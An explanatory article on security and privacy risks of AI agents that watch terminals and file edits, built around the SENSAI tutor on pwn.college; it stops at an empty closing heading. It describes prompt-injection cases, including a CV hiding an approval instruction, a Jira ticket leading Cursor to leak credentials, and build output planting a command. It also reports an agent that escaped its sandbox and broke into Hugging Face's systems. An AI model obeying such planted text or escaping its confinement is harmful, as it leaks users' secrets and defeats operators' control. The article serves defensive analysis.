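# Security risks of AI agents that observe user terminals and file edits

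## What does an AI agent see when it watches a terminal, and who could be harmed?

An observing agent is an AI system that receives a user's terminal output or file changes as input. A terminal is a text window where a person types commands and reads the computer's output. Some observing agents are tutors that answer students' questions, and others are coding assistants, many of which can also run commands and edit files. In both cases, the user has less to explain because the model already has the error message and the code.

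Beginners explain their problems badly, and this is where a tutor that sees their terminal and files helps most. In *SENSAI*, Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025) describe the tutor of that name, which they built for pwn.college, a free Arizona State University platform where people learn computer security by attacking practice programs. One learner pasted part of an error into the chat and left out the line that showed the fault. SENSAI read the rest from the terminal and explained the error, which an experienced peer on the course's chat server had failed to do. After their last message to the tutor, learners took a median of 3 minutes 55 seconds to solve the exercise if their terminal or files had kept changing throughout the session, and 7 minutes 20 seconds if the tutor had received no terminal or file data. People who keep trying things probably finish sooner with or without a tutor,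 so the gap may well overstate how much seeing the terminal and files helps.

Letting an agent watch a terminal and file edits also creates risks, because terminals and project files can contain passwords and private work, and they contain a lot of text that strangers wrote.

### The machine underneath

On Linux, the operating system that pwn.college's learners use, the terminal is a window. A separate program inside it, called the shell, reads each command, runs it and prints the result, as Ubuntu's *The Linux command line for beginners* explains. Most commands start a process, which is a running program. Every process belongs to a user account, and every file has permissions that determine which accounts can read, change or run it. If a user with an ordinary account tries to display the system's file of encrypted passwords, the terminal shows "Permission denied".

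A process normally has all the rights of the person who started it, so a compiler, a game and a piece of malware launched from the same account can all open that person's private files. Root, the administrator's account, is not bound by file permissions. It can change or delete any file, rewrite the firewall's rules and shut the machine down while other people are using it. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody granted, and the usual goal is root access.

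The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces all this. A process must request that the kernel open a file or send data over the network, and the kernel checks the permissions before doing so. A flaw in the kernel can therefore undo the permissions for every account at once.

Operators who want to separate users more strongly can give each one a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel, or a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. A container looks much like a virtual machine from the inside. A user who lists the running processes sees only the container's own, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Container Isolation* points out. But all containers on a host share its kernel, and the isolation between them exists entirely within that kernel, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Working with Docker Containers*.

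The reason to accept this is that containers let many students share one server. *DOJO* (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024), which describes the software behind pwn.college, reports that a server with 40 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory ran containers for 250 students at a time with no noticeable slowdown. KYPO, a comparable platform, gives each student virtual machines, and its developers recommend that large classes run these machines on the students' own computers.

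### One stretch of text

A language model receives terminal activity as part of a single sequence of text, which it continues one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a learner asks SENSAI a question, software on the server gathers the recent terminal output and the recently edited files. It combines them with the platform's standing instructions, the exercise description, the earlier conversation and the new question, then sends all of this text, called the context, to a model that another company runs. The model has no other information about the learner's work, and Nelson and colleagues found that SENSAI often misunderstood questions when the learner had cleared the terminal or had not yet run the exercise.

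The platform's staff wrote the instructions in the text the model reads, and the learner wrote the question, but the terminal output can come from any program the learner has run or any file the learner has displayed. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are only more text. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". In the post's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if its user had given them.

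Engineers have fixed the same flaw in older technology. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a telephone network that carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so whistling into a phone could operate the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix, a form of query in which nothing a user types can run as a command.

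Whether language models will ever be able to separate trusted from untrusted text is in dispute. David C thinks there is a good chance that they never will, and expects labelling and training only to make attacks rarer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, also blame the fact that models receive both kinds of text in a single stream, but they leave open that a later design could separate them. On either view, some injections will succeed against today's systems, and the damage will depend on what the system can do next.

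### Answering, acting and storing

SENSAI can only reply with text, so a successful injection would produce a bad answer. Liu and colleagues reason that the user of a chat system can review such text and reject it. An expert can, but a student who knows little about security may well type whatever command the tutor suggests. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) studied SENSAI over a semester, and 227 of the 293 students in its survey analysis called themselves "not at all" or "slightly" knowledgeable about security. SENSAI has also misled learners without an attacker's help. It once falsely told a learner that the platform used its own simplified numbering for requests to the kernel.

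The more certain exposure with a tutor of this kind is to the model provider, which receives terminal and file text with each question unless the student turns this sharing off. Tompkins and colleagues found that students rarely did.

Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code are acting agents. A program around the model extracts commands from the model's replies and runs them with the permissions of the user who started it. Many users turn off approval for each command because it slows their work, so planted text can lead to an action without a person approving it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking project tasks, caused Cursor to leak secrets from the project and cloud credentials from the user's machine. David C recommends assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

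An agent that can act can also do damage without any attack. *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposal for confining coding agents, lists two such hazards alongside deliberate attacks. Agents working in parallel can overwrite each other's edits, and a single agent reorganising a project can break the code in dozens of files.

A collector, the software that records terminal output and file changes, may also store them for later. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a collector with a wider scope, Computer History for ChatGPT on Macs. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026) lists it in a register of AI incidents and hazards. The feature is off by default. When turned on, it summarizes activity across applications, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex can use the summaries in later sessions.

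According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, the raw records of Mac activity disappear after 48 hours, but the summaries stay on the disk as unencrypted text until somebody deletes them. OpenAI warns that other programs under the same account may be able to read the summaries, and that giving a model so much ongoing context raises the chance of prompt injection. The feature's earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, used screenshots and carried the same two warnings.

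Storing what the agent sees makes both risks last longer. A confidential figure that was on the screen for ten seconds could remain in a file for months, and a planted sentence that is copied into a summary could enter the agent's context again in a session unrelated to the page it came from.

Researchers also collect this data. Tompkins and colleagues kept 142,526 questions from the 309 of 720 enrolled students who consented, along with the terminal and file text that accompanied them. They anonymised the logs and withheld the raw data because publishing it might let someone identify a student. To sort the questions into types, they sent each one, with its terminal and file text, to GPT-5.2. The same terminal output had already left the platform once, when GPT-4o answered the students.

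Real systems mix these arrangements. SENSAI both tutored and collected data during that semester. Codex, when Computer History is switched on, both takes actions and draws on stored data.

### What is worth attacking, and who might try

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what they want to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker can already do. For an observing agent, the first asset to protect is credentials. *Aegis OS* lists the usual places in a home directory that hold them, including those for the keys for logging in to other machines, the passwords for cloud services, and the tokens for publishing software. The second asset is coursework. DOJO keeps each student's home directory from one exercise to the next, so old solutions and private scripts accumulate there. The other assets are the files of other users on the server and the host machine itself,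 which has control over all of them.

A teaching platform also has to protect the answers to its exercises. On pwn.college, each exercise stores a string of text, called the flag, in a file that only root can read. To get the flag, the learner has to exploit a practice program that runs with root privileges.

An outsider can attack without an account on the server. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write or rename files in a project that the victim later opens, for instance by contributing to it under a false pretext. The attacker can plant text in the project's introduction, its source code, or a file of standing instructions that coding assistants load automatically. A downloaded project is both untrusted code, which can do harm when it runs, and untrusted data, which can do harm when the model reads it. *Sandlock* (2026),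 a design for confining agents on Linux, draws this distinction.

The learner may also be the attacker. Nelson and colleagues kept the solutions out of SENSAI's context because they assumed that security students would try to trick the tutor into revealing them. Tompkins and colleagues classed only 3.5% of the questions as requests for the full solution and saw no systematic attempts to get around the tutor's instructions. But those students had agreed to have their chats recorded, and the tutor had no solution to give away, so the finding is weak evidence of how a determined person with something to gain would behave.

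This evidence also covers only enrolled students. *Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger et al., 2026) reports that more than 50,000 people had solved at least one exercise, and about a tenth of them came from the university. Anyone can sign up, and the advanced exercises teach kernel exploitation, so a learner's possible attackers include other learners on the same server who have some training.

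Insiders have access by design. DOJO lets instructors view and control a student's desktop or log in to the student's container, and instructors tell students this at the start of the course. They use this access to help students who are stuck and to catch cheating. Anyone who stole an instructor's password would have the same access. The model provider is also an insider, since it receives the context in readable form. Tompkins and colleagues had training on the data disabled, but that setting does not prevent the provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems, from reading a request.

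*SideKernel* (2026), which proposes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the reason for its bad behaviour. An injected instruction, a flaw in training or a simple mistake can each lead an agent to delete a directory, and a barrier that stops the deletion in one case will stop it in the others. The paper cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one intended it to.

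Threat models also differ in what they leave out, which makes their results hard to compare. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) assumes the attacker has complete control of the model and every program the agent runs, but it excludes kernel and sandbox escapes. A tool could meet every goal in that paper and still leave a roomful of students exposed to a single kernel flaw.

### A class of 250 and four routes of harm

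Suppose 250 learners share one server, each in a container, as on pwn.college at a busy hour. One of them downloads a project from a public site and types `make`, which builds a program by following instructions included with the project. Ubuntu's tutorial lists `make` among the signs that software comes from outside the official sources. The project's instructions run with the learner's permissions and print a few hundred lines, and the build fails. The learner asks the AI tutor why. The tutor's software sends the question, the terminal output and the last saved file to the model provider.

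Harm can follow by four routes.

- Data going out to the model. No attacker is necessary here. If the build printed an access token, or if the last saved file holds a password, the provider receives it along with the question.

- Instructions coming in. The project's author can have the build print a sentence meant for an AI reader, which recommends a certain command as the remedy for the error. The tutor may pass the advice on. An acting agent in its place might run the command itself.

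- A break through the kernel. The build's instructions are code, and that code makes its requests to the same kernel as the programs of the other 249 learners. If the kernel has a flaw that the project's author knows how to use, the code can get out of its container and reach their files and the host. This is the only one of the four routes on which the isolation itself has to fail.

- Files or services that something outside the sandbox trusts. The build may write a file exactly where it has permission to write, and a program elsewhere may run that file later. *Aegis OS* gives the examples of build files and of the small scripts that the version-control program Git runs whenever someone records a change. An instructor who copies the learner's folder to a laptop to help could set one off. DOJO's designers met a version of this problem inside their own platform. Learners can start an exercise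 in a practice mode, with root's rights and a dummy flag, and their home directory follows them from there into the graded mode. The platform therefore attaches the home directory under a rule that no program stored in it can confer root's rights on whoever runs it.

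## How is the view collected, and can the collector be attacked?

SENSAI observes a learner's work through the server's kernel, so the learner has nothing to install or switch on. Every line learners print and every file they save passes through this kernel, which the platform's staff can instrument. Nelson and colleagues built the tutor around that access.

### One question, step by step

In the paper's example, a learner writes a program in assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions. The learner saves the file and runs the assembler, which prints an error.

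The assembler asks the kernel to write the error to a terminal device, the kernel's end of the terminal window. SENSAI records the text at this point with a kprobe, a hook that runs extra code each time the kernel calls a particular function. That code is an eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) program that copies the text. eBPF is a part of Linux that checks small programs for safety and then runs them inside the kernel.

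A collector can monitor saved files with fanotify, a Linux service that notifies a program when somebody opens or changes a file. The notice identifies the file but does not contain the new text, so the collector has to read the file afterwards.

The learner then types a question into a chat page. Software called the SENSAI Core assembles the context, including the staff's standing instructions (the system prompt). According to pwn.college's *Using the Dojo*, the tutor also has information about common problems with each exercise.

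The system prompt instructs the model to guide learners with questions, decline unrelated requests, and send people to the course's chat server when it is unsure. It also states that the learner has to manipulate a program with root privileges to read the flag. Because of this statement, and with little terminal text to contradict it, SENSAI assumed there was a flaw to exploit even in exercises that only require the learner to send a certain packet or write a short program. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can mislead beginners.

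The chat history leaves out old copies of the terminal and files to save money. The model sees only the current copies, so it cannot compare a file with an earlier version unless someone described that version in the chat.

The Core sends the request to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that SENSAI used at the time. The model first writes reasoning, which the Core hides from the learner, and then an answer. If the learner edits the file and asks again, the next request includes a new copy of it. In the semester that Tompkins and colleagues studied, this copy was the latest saved version, so the tutor could not see unsaved edits.

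### What the view is worth

Over about a year, 2,742 people used the AI tutor SENSAI, exchanging 178,074 messages with it in 15,413 sessions. The model cost $1,979, or about 13 cents a session, and roughly 80% of that was for input text.

To estimate how much the terminal and file text contributed, Nelson and colleagues measured the time from each learner's last message to the solution and grouped the sessions by how much the tutor could see. A session had "active context" if the learner sent at least two messages and did something that changed the terminal or a file before each one.

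| What the tutor received | Median time to solve | 65th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Active context | 3 min 55 s | 10 min 59 s |
| Some context | 7 min 5 s | 30 min 24 s |
| No context | 7 min 20 s | 48 min 14 s |

The gap is widest among the slower solvers, whose problems Nelson and colleagues presume were harder. They conclude that context is crucial to the tutor's performance.

The comparison cannot establish that. Nobody assigned learners to the three groups, so persistent learners end up with active context. The groups also differ in how much work remains when timing starts. A learner who asks about an exercise before touching it, and never asks again, counts as having no context and still has the whole exercise to do, while a learner with active context has already worked through several rounds.

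At the median, sessions with some context (the middle row) were only 15 seconds faster than sessions with none. Active sessions are a subset of that middle group, so the rest of the group must have been slower than its median suggests, and perhaps no faster than sessions where the tutor never saw the learner's work. Most of the gap at the median therefore seems to come from the learner's activity. At the 65th percentile, sessions with some context were much faster than sessions with none, so context may help on harder problems.

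Tompkins and colleagues' data come a little closer to a test. In 1,196 conversations, or 4.7% of the total, the student stopped sharing terminal and file text partway through. After adjusting for conversation length and course module, the odds that these students solved the exercise were 1.13 times those in other conversations (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.38), which is not a significant difference. But the students chose when to stop sharing, and the tutor had already seen some of their work. A proper experiment would withhold the terminal text from randomly chosen questions.

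Comparisons of the tutor as a whole have similar problems. The median learner solved an exercise 23 minutes after first asking SENSAI and 1 hour 43 minutes after first asking on the chat server. Nelson and colleagues point out that learners may have taken their harder questions to the chat server after SENSAI didn't help. In a survey, 78% of respondents agreed that the tutor was useful, but only 42 people answered. Tompkins and colleagues found no measurable advantage in module grades for students who had at least two conversations with the tutor in a module over those who had one or none.

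Students also kept telling the tutor things that the collector was supposed to supply. In 12.2% of their messages they pasted code or terminal output with no comment, and in another 9.6% they reported something they had observed. The collector could not reach some of this information. For example, one student pasted code from Binary Ninja, a software analysis program that runs in its own graphical window and so prints nothing to a terminal. Other students may not have known what the tutor could already see, and Tompkins and colleagues recommend that future tutors show this to students.

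### Other ways to watch

A collector does not have to be in the kernel. Most of the alternatives need fewer rights and see less.

A shell hook is a small addition to the shell's settings that records each command when the user presses Enter. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for gathering the commands that people type in security exercises. A list of commands shows what a learner tried, but not the error that came back. It also omits commands typed into a debugger or a Python session, because these never reach the shell.

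An editor can also record what happens inside it. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web programming page that logs 37 types of event, including typing, deleting, pasting, running code and moving the mouse. The student's browser records the time of each event in milliseconds and sends a batch to the server every five seconds. This captures much that SENSAI misses, such as text that the student wrote and then deleted without saving. In a preliminary classroom comparison, the share of gaps between questions in which students did no work of their own fell from 50.0% to 20.7% when the tutor received information about what students had been doing.

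Even with such a detailed log, the software that interprets TutorTrace's events has to infer from pauses whether a student is thinking. Its output agreed almost perfectly with human experts' judgments of when students were writing new code, but agreement was weak for when they were reading over their code (0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A session recorder, such as the Linux command `script`, saves everything that appears in one terminal. Somebody has to start it, and it doesn't record other terminals the user opens.

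Acting agents hardly need a collector for their own work, because the software that runs their commands also receives the output. That software does not capture what the user does in a separate terminal unless the user shares it.

| Collector | Rights it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel probes with fanotify | Root's rights, or most of them, on the host | Graphical programs, web pages, unsaved edits |
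| Shell hook | The user's own | Output, and commands typed into other programs |
| Editor or web page | The user's own, or only a browser page | Work done outside the editor |
| Session recorder | The user's own | Other terminals, and file changes that nobody displays |
| Agent that runs the commands | The user's own | What the user does elsewhere |

Learners can tamper with a collector that runs with their own permissions by editing the shell's settings, stopping the recorder or sending false events from the browser. A platform that uses the logs to detect cheating has good reason to worry about this, but it matters much less for a tutor, because a learner who feeds it false text mostly gets worse help. For a tutor, the benefit of collecting in the kernel is that it works with any shell and text editor, in every terminal, without the learner's cooperation. But the platform then has to run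 a privileged program that reads whatever its learners choose to print.

### The rights a kernel collector needs

Linux divides root's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. Loading an eBPF program that traces the kernel has traditionally required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also covers many unrelated jobs. Newer kernels let a tracing program use a narrower pair instead, CAP_BPF and a capability for performance monitoring. *Cross Container Attacks* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed study of eBPF on cloud services, found that this pair still allows a hostile program to steal information and disrupt other programs.

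eBPF tracing works across container boundaries. A probe on a kernel function runs whenever any process on the machine calls that function, regardless of container. eBPF also provides functions that can read or change another process's memory, or stop the process. Someone who can load tracing programs from inside a container can therefore reach everyone else's processes on the same kernel without exploiting a kernel bug.

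He et al. tested this on 11 online programming platforms. Five let users load eBPF programs, and the researchers escaped their container on all five. Three of these gave each user a separate virtual machine, which kept the researchers away from other customers. The other two, LanQiao and EduCoder, put several users on one kernel, so an attacker could have reached other users' files. EduCoder had granted CAP_SYS_ADMIN to every container because a few courses, including one on eBPF, needed it. Both companies restricted eBPF after hearing of the problem. The study also covered five online compilers and eight services that build and test software. All 13 had already blocked the system call that loads eBPF programs.

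SENSAI reverses the arrangement, with the platform loading the probe to watch the learners. Nelson and colleagues do not state which account or container the collector runs in. pwn.college's published installation instructions start its whole platform in a container with Docker's "privileged" option, which grants every capability. The collector therefore probably has enough power to take over the host, and anyone who took over the collector would have that power too.

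If learners ever gained the right to load eBPF programs, they could also attack the collector from the kernel. He et al. examined cloud security products that consist of a probe in the kernel, a program that gathers the records and a server that analyses them. SENSAI has much the same parts. A hostile eBPF program could interfere at each step, so that the probe reported nothing or the records never arrived. The researchers tested their attacks on the security products of four large cloud companies. One product warned that a suspicious eBPF program had started, but none detected the program tampering with processes outside its container.

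He et al. propose a remedy in which the kernel keeps a set of markers for each process. Some markers limit which eBPF functions the process may use. Others can block all tracing of a sensitive process, even by a program with permission to trace. A teaching platform could use these markers to stop its own collector from tracing programs that hold passwords or keys.

### Flaws in the check on eBPF programs

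Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a kernel component called the verifier checks the code and rejects any program that might run forever or access memory it should not. According to *SoK*, a survey of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, the kernel performs no further memory checks on a program that passes, and the functions that the program calls rely on the verifier to have approved their inputs.

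The verifier has grown to more than 22,000 lines of code, 11 times its original size, and it makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues wrote, an automated testing system had reported 325 memory errors in the kernel's eBPF code since 2016, more than half of them since 2023, and 45 were still unfixed.

To save time, the verifier skips a path through a program if it resembles one already found safe. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier failed to track that one value depended on another, so it skipped dangerous paths, and a program could then reach memory outside its limits. The repair is to track the dependency. In other cases, the verifier lacked a necessary check. In CVE-2021-4204, for example, it did not properly examine the inputs to some of the kernel's own functions.

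These flaws help an attacker who can load eBPF programs. *SafeBPF* (2024), a proposal to add hardware protection to eBPF, cites the flaws as the reason most versions of Linux restrict who can load such programs. On a platform with that restriction, a learner cannot exploit the verifier directly, because the only eBPF program loaded is the one the staff wrote.

The remaining danger is an accidental bug in the staff's program, which runs in the kernel and handles text that learners control. If the program contained a memory error that the verifier missed, an unusual line of output could trigger it. This seems unlikely for a program that only copies text. Huang and colleagues analysed public eBPF programs and proved that more than 96% of their memory operations were safe.

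### Output that the learner controls

Terminal output is a stream of bytes, some of which are commands for the terminal to move the cursor, change colours or erase a line. A progress bar, for example, may overwrite itself several hundred times. The collector's designers have to decide how to handle these commands, and Nelson and colleagues do not describe how SENSAI handles them.

If the collector passes the raw stream along, the model receives text that the program erased before the learner could read it. An attacker could use this to hide a prompt injection from the learner. If the collector instead works out what was on the screen, it needs a parser to interpret every control sequence in the stream, including malformed ones. Memory errors are common in such parsers, so a crafted line could crash the collector for the whole class or, in the worst case, let an attacker take it over.

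The usual defence is to split the program in two. A very small, highly privileged part only copies the bytes. A separate process with almost no rights interprets them, preferably written in a language that prevents memory errors. An attacker who took over this second process would gain little. Giving each learner their own interpreting process would also keep a crash from affecting the rest of the class.

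Long output causes a different kind of failure. Android's source code includes a tool that uses eBPF to copy terminal output much as SENSAI does. It copies each piece of output in fixed-size blocks, up to a fixed number, and ignores the rest. If a program wrote a very long message in a single write, the tool would lose the end, where the error often is.

The tool also copies the text from the program's memory as the kernel begins to handle it, before the kernel makes its own copy. A program written to exploit this gap could change the text between the two copies, so the log would not match the screen. Even without an attacker, such a probe can fail after a kernel update. Linux 5.11 changed the inputs of the function that the tool watches, and the tool's developers had to write a second version of the probe. Kernel developers do not promise to keep internal functions the same, so platform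 staff have to retest the collector whenever they update the kernel.

A program can also print faster than the collector can read. The records wait in a buffer of limited size, and when it fills up, some are lost. If all 250 learners in the earlier example shared one buffer, a single runaway loop could push out other people's output, and their tutor would answer from an incomplete record. The teaching platform EDURange has a logger, *demo bpf tty logger*, that hooks the kernel's terminal functions for the whole machine. A logger with that reach could flood itself if it printed its records to a terminal, because it would capture its own output, print that, and capture it again.

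Flooding also costs money, since the platform pays for every word it sends to the model. Separate limits for each learner would contain both problems. The collector should also mark where it dropped text, so the model does not treat a partial log as complete.

EDURange's logger also hooks a function that handles what people type, so it could record a password that the screen never shows. Nelson and colleagues describe only recording output, which avoids that leak.

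### Whose terminal is it?

The probe runs for every process on the machine, so the collector must match each piece of text to a learner. Account names do not distinguish learners because, according to SENSAI's system prompt, they work under the name "hacker". Process and terminal numbers are also ambiguous, since each container usually numbers its own separately and the same low numbers appear in many containers.

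If SENSAI matched a terminal to the wrong learner, one student's terminal text would end up in another student's request. The second student's tutor might then quote the first student's code, or could follow an instruction the first student had planted. Nelson and colleagues report no such mix-up, and do not explain how SENSAI matches terminals to learners.

He et al. found the same weakness in all the existing tools they examined for deciding which programs may use eBPF. The tools recognised a trusted program by its location on the disk, its process number and its container's labels, but an attacker in the same container could create a process that matched on all of these. They suggest that the software that starts containers should give each trusted process a unique identifier for the kernel to check. A collector could similarly label each record, inside the kernel, with an identifier that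 the platform assigned when it created the container. Identifiers should not be reused, or the last output from an old container could be attributed to the next learner.

Another approach is to limit the probe to a single container. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review, describes saBPF, which uses eBPF to audit individual containers. A collector that could see only one learner's container could not misplace another learner's text.

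### Between the notice and the reading

Fanotify notifies the collector after a file has changed, and the file can change again in the moment before the collector reads it. Usually this is harmless, and the tutor receives a slightly newer version or one that the editor hasn't finished writing.

The collector is open to attack if it looks up the saved file by name and opens it with root's rights. On Linux, a file name can be a link to another file. A learner who replaced the saved file with a link at the right moment could make the collector read a file the learner has no permission to open. On pwn.college, an obvious target would be the flag. The collector would put the flag into the tutor's context, and the learner would only have to get the tutor to repeat it. This would defeat the decision to keep solutions out of the context.

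Such a design is vulnerable if the collector checks one file and then opens another. Fanotify can avoid this by giving the collector an open file descriptor for the changed file, which still refers to that file even if someone gives its name to a different one. Alternatively, the collector can take on the learner's permissions before it opens anything, so that the kernel refuses any file the learner could not have read. Nelson and colleagues do not state which method SENSAI uses. They tested how well the tutor teaches but report no security test of the collector.

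## What private material leaves the machine?

A collector that works as designed will still copy passwords and access tokens, because ordinary commands print them. An access token is a string that a program uses in place of a password, and it usually works for anyone who has it.

### How secrets reach the screen

Programmers often keep tokens out of source code by storing them in a configuration file or in an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to every program it starts. But a build script that prints its settings when it fails may print the variable too, and a learner who displays a configuration file to check one line also displays any tokens in it. If the learner edits the file, it becomes the latest saved file, which SENSAI sends with the next question.

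Programs that ask for a password normally hide what the user types. But if the user types the password too early, at the shell prompt, the shell tries to run it as a command and prints it in an error message.

A less obvious route is command output. In a case described in *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), a debugging command listed the running programs, along with the full command that had started each one. One of those commands contained a key for a cloud AI service as a fallback value, so the key entered the agent's transcript and stayed there for later turns, although the user had never typed it into the chat. *SlotGuard* also counts file paths as private material and gives an example of a single path that reveals a user's name, a company and an employee's layoff.

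### How often it happens

The closest measurement comes from Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*. They searched the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026 and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Many may have been false alarms, since only 208 matches were high-confidence. Those 208 came from five tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but it shows that agent logs can repeat one exposed token dozens of times.

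GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted about 29 million new secrets published in code on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Of the code changes made with Claude Code, 3.2% leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to publish. People who use Claude Code may also write more programs that need keys.

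*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds that a vendor's count of secrets depends on what its detector recognises and how it treats duplicates, and that a secret may no longer have worked when it was found. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that did check validity. It found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other tools.

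These GitHub figures describe published code, so they do not show how often a secret reaches a model. Neither SENSAI study reports how many secrets were in the terminal text it collected. A student who only does exercises may have no valuable token on the platform.

### One token and its copies

Suppose the learner whose build failed had stored a token for a code-hosting site, and the build printed it. On a platform that works as pwn.college did during the 2025 study, the token could end up in all of these places.

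| Copy | Who can read it | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file in the home directory | The learner's programs, instructors, platform staff | Delete it |
| Collector's record of the terminal | Platform staff | Nothing, once the token has appeared |
| Request to the model, and the provider's logs | The provider | Turn off sharing before asking |
| Chat history, if the tutor repeats the token | The provider again, with every question | Restart the exercise |
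| Research log | Researchers, and the provider again during labelling | Refuse consent or ask for removal |

Private material can also leave the machine through the chat history, which is easy to overlook. If the learner notices the token and clears the terminal, the next request omits that output. But Nelson and colleagues designed SENSAI to resend the tutor's earlier answers and its hidden reasoning, so if the model quoted the token in either, it would be sent again with each new question. The hidden reasoning is worse because the learner cannot see the token there.

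Outsiders cannot easily establish what happens to data at the provider. Disabling training, as Tompkins and colleagues did, does not delete anything. Xia and Park note that providers may still log or cache requests, and that a fault in ChatGPT once showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) describes the privacy documents for coding assistants as so long and full of jargon that developers cannot tell what happens to the code they submit. A platform needs a contract that states how long the provider keeps requests, who may read them, and whether those terms cover caches and backups.

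Research creates more copies and keeps them for longer. To develop their question categories, two members of Tompkins and colleagues' team classified 4,000 questions by hand, with access to the terminal and file text because some questions, such as "next?", mean little without it. The team then tested GPT-5.2 in eight rounds of 500 questions before sending it the full set to label. Every round drew from the same 1,500 questions, so some must have gone to the model several times. Each submission included the captured text and the tutor's answer.

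The course ran in spring 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, so the team still held the terminal text at least half a year after the course ended. The ethics appendix mentions disabling training for the models that powered the tutor, but it doesn't mention the labelling.

Nelson and Shoshitaishvili explain that instructors can see even the graphical programs on a student's desktop and can read the student's saved scripts afterwards. An instructor who opens the student's folder to help with a build could find a token there by accident.

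Users of coding assistants may publish their own logs. Some tools export chat histories into the project folder, so a developer who uploads the project uploads them too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gathered 14,789 such sessions from 1,441 repositories on GitHub. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 635,886 sessions from agents that run on GitHub's own servers. Researchers built these collections to study how agents behave, but an attacker could search the same public material for keys.

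### What the students agreed to

Tompkins and colleagues asked students for consent twice, before they began using the tutor and again after the end-of-semester survey. They excluded anyone who declined either time, and participants could ask to be removed later. Students earned 1% extra credit for completing the survey whether or not they consented. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the team writes that it designed the procedures to comply with FERPA, the US law on student education records. The board had ruled the earlier SENSAI study exempt.

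The ethics appendix states that students who refused to join the study could still use the tutor, and that the team collected no research data from them. Their terminal text would still have gone to OpenAI whenever they asked a question with sharing on. Turning off sharing was a separate choice, and a student who had only refused to join the study might have thought that sharing was off too. Unlike the appendix, the main text says students had to consent to log collection before using the tutor.

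The team judged the privacy risk to be low partly because the exercise container "holds no student data and exists only during the attempt". This seems to contradict the fact that each student keeps the same home directory from one exercise to the next. A student who opens an old script containing a key exposes the key to the tutor. The key would also remain in the research log even if the student's name were replaced with a number.

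### What the students seemed to know

Students turned off sharing partway through only 4.7% of conversations, and little in the data suggests that they did so for privacy. In those conversations, the odds that a question was about what to do next were 1.26 times as high, and students reported what they had observed somewhat less often. Tompkins and colleagues think this suggests that sharing is related to the kind of question a student is asking. The survey had no section on privacy. Students who left sharing on may have wanted better answers, or may never have thought about it.

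Students' habit of pasting in code and output suggests that many did not know what the tutor could see. They supplied information by hand in 21.8% of messages overall, 25.0% in the first module and 24.4% in the last, so the habit persisted through the semester. These figures are not conclusive, because pasting can also be a sensible way to point out the important lines in a long terminal history. According to the appendix, students knew that their questions went to an AI system, but they may not have known that their last saved file was sent too.

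This gap in understanding is more serious when the recorder captures more detail. TutorTrace, the web programming page described earlier, records text that a student types into the chat box and deletes before sending. It also records what the student highlights or copies, when the browser tab is hidden, and the mouse position every 50 milliseconds. Researchers can replay the whole session. If a student pastes a token by mistake and deletes it a second later, the token stays in the log because the paste event includes the pasted text.

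Barron and colleagues have published their dataset of about 180,000 events from 480 students. Their paper does not report how the students consented to the release or whether anyone removed personal text first. The risk is probably small, since each student spent 10 or 15 minutes on a set task about lists. The same recorder in a student's everyday editor would collect far more sensitive material.

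Other research teams have taken more visible precautions. *SWE-chat* (2026) includes only developers who opted in to logging and published their logs, and it uses one program to remove names and addresses and another to remove credentials. TraceLab, a dataset described in *AgentLogs*, leaves out prompts, tool inputs and agent output. This protects developers better, but it prevents researchers from using the dataset to study what developers asked.

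### Redaction by pattern

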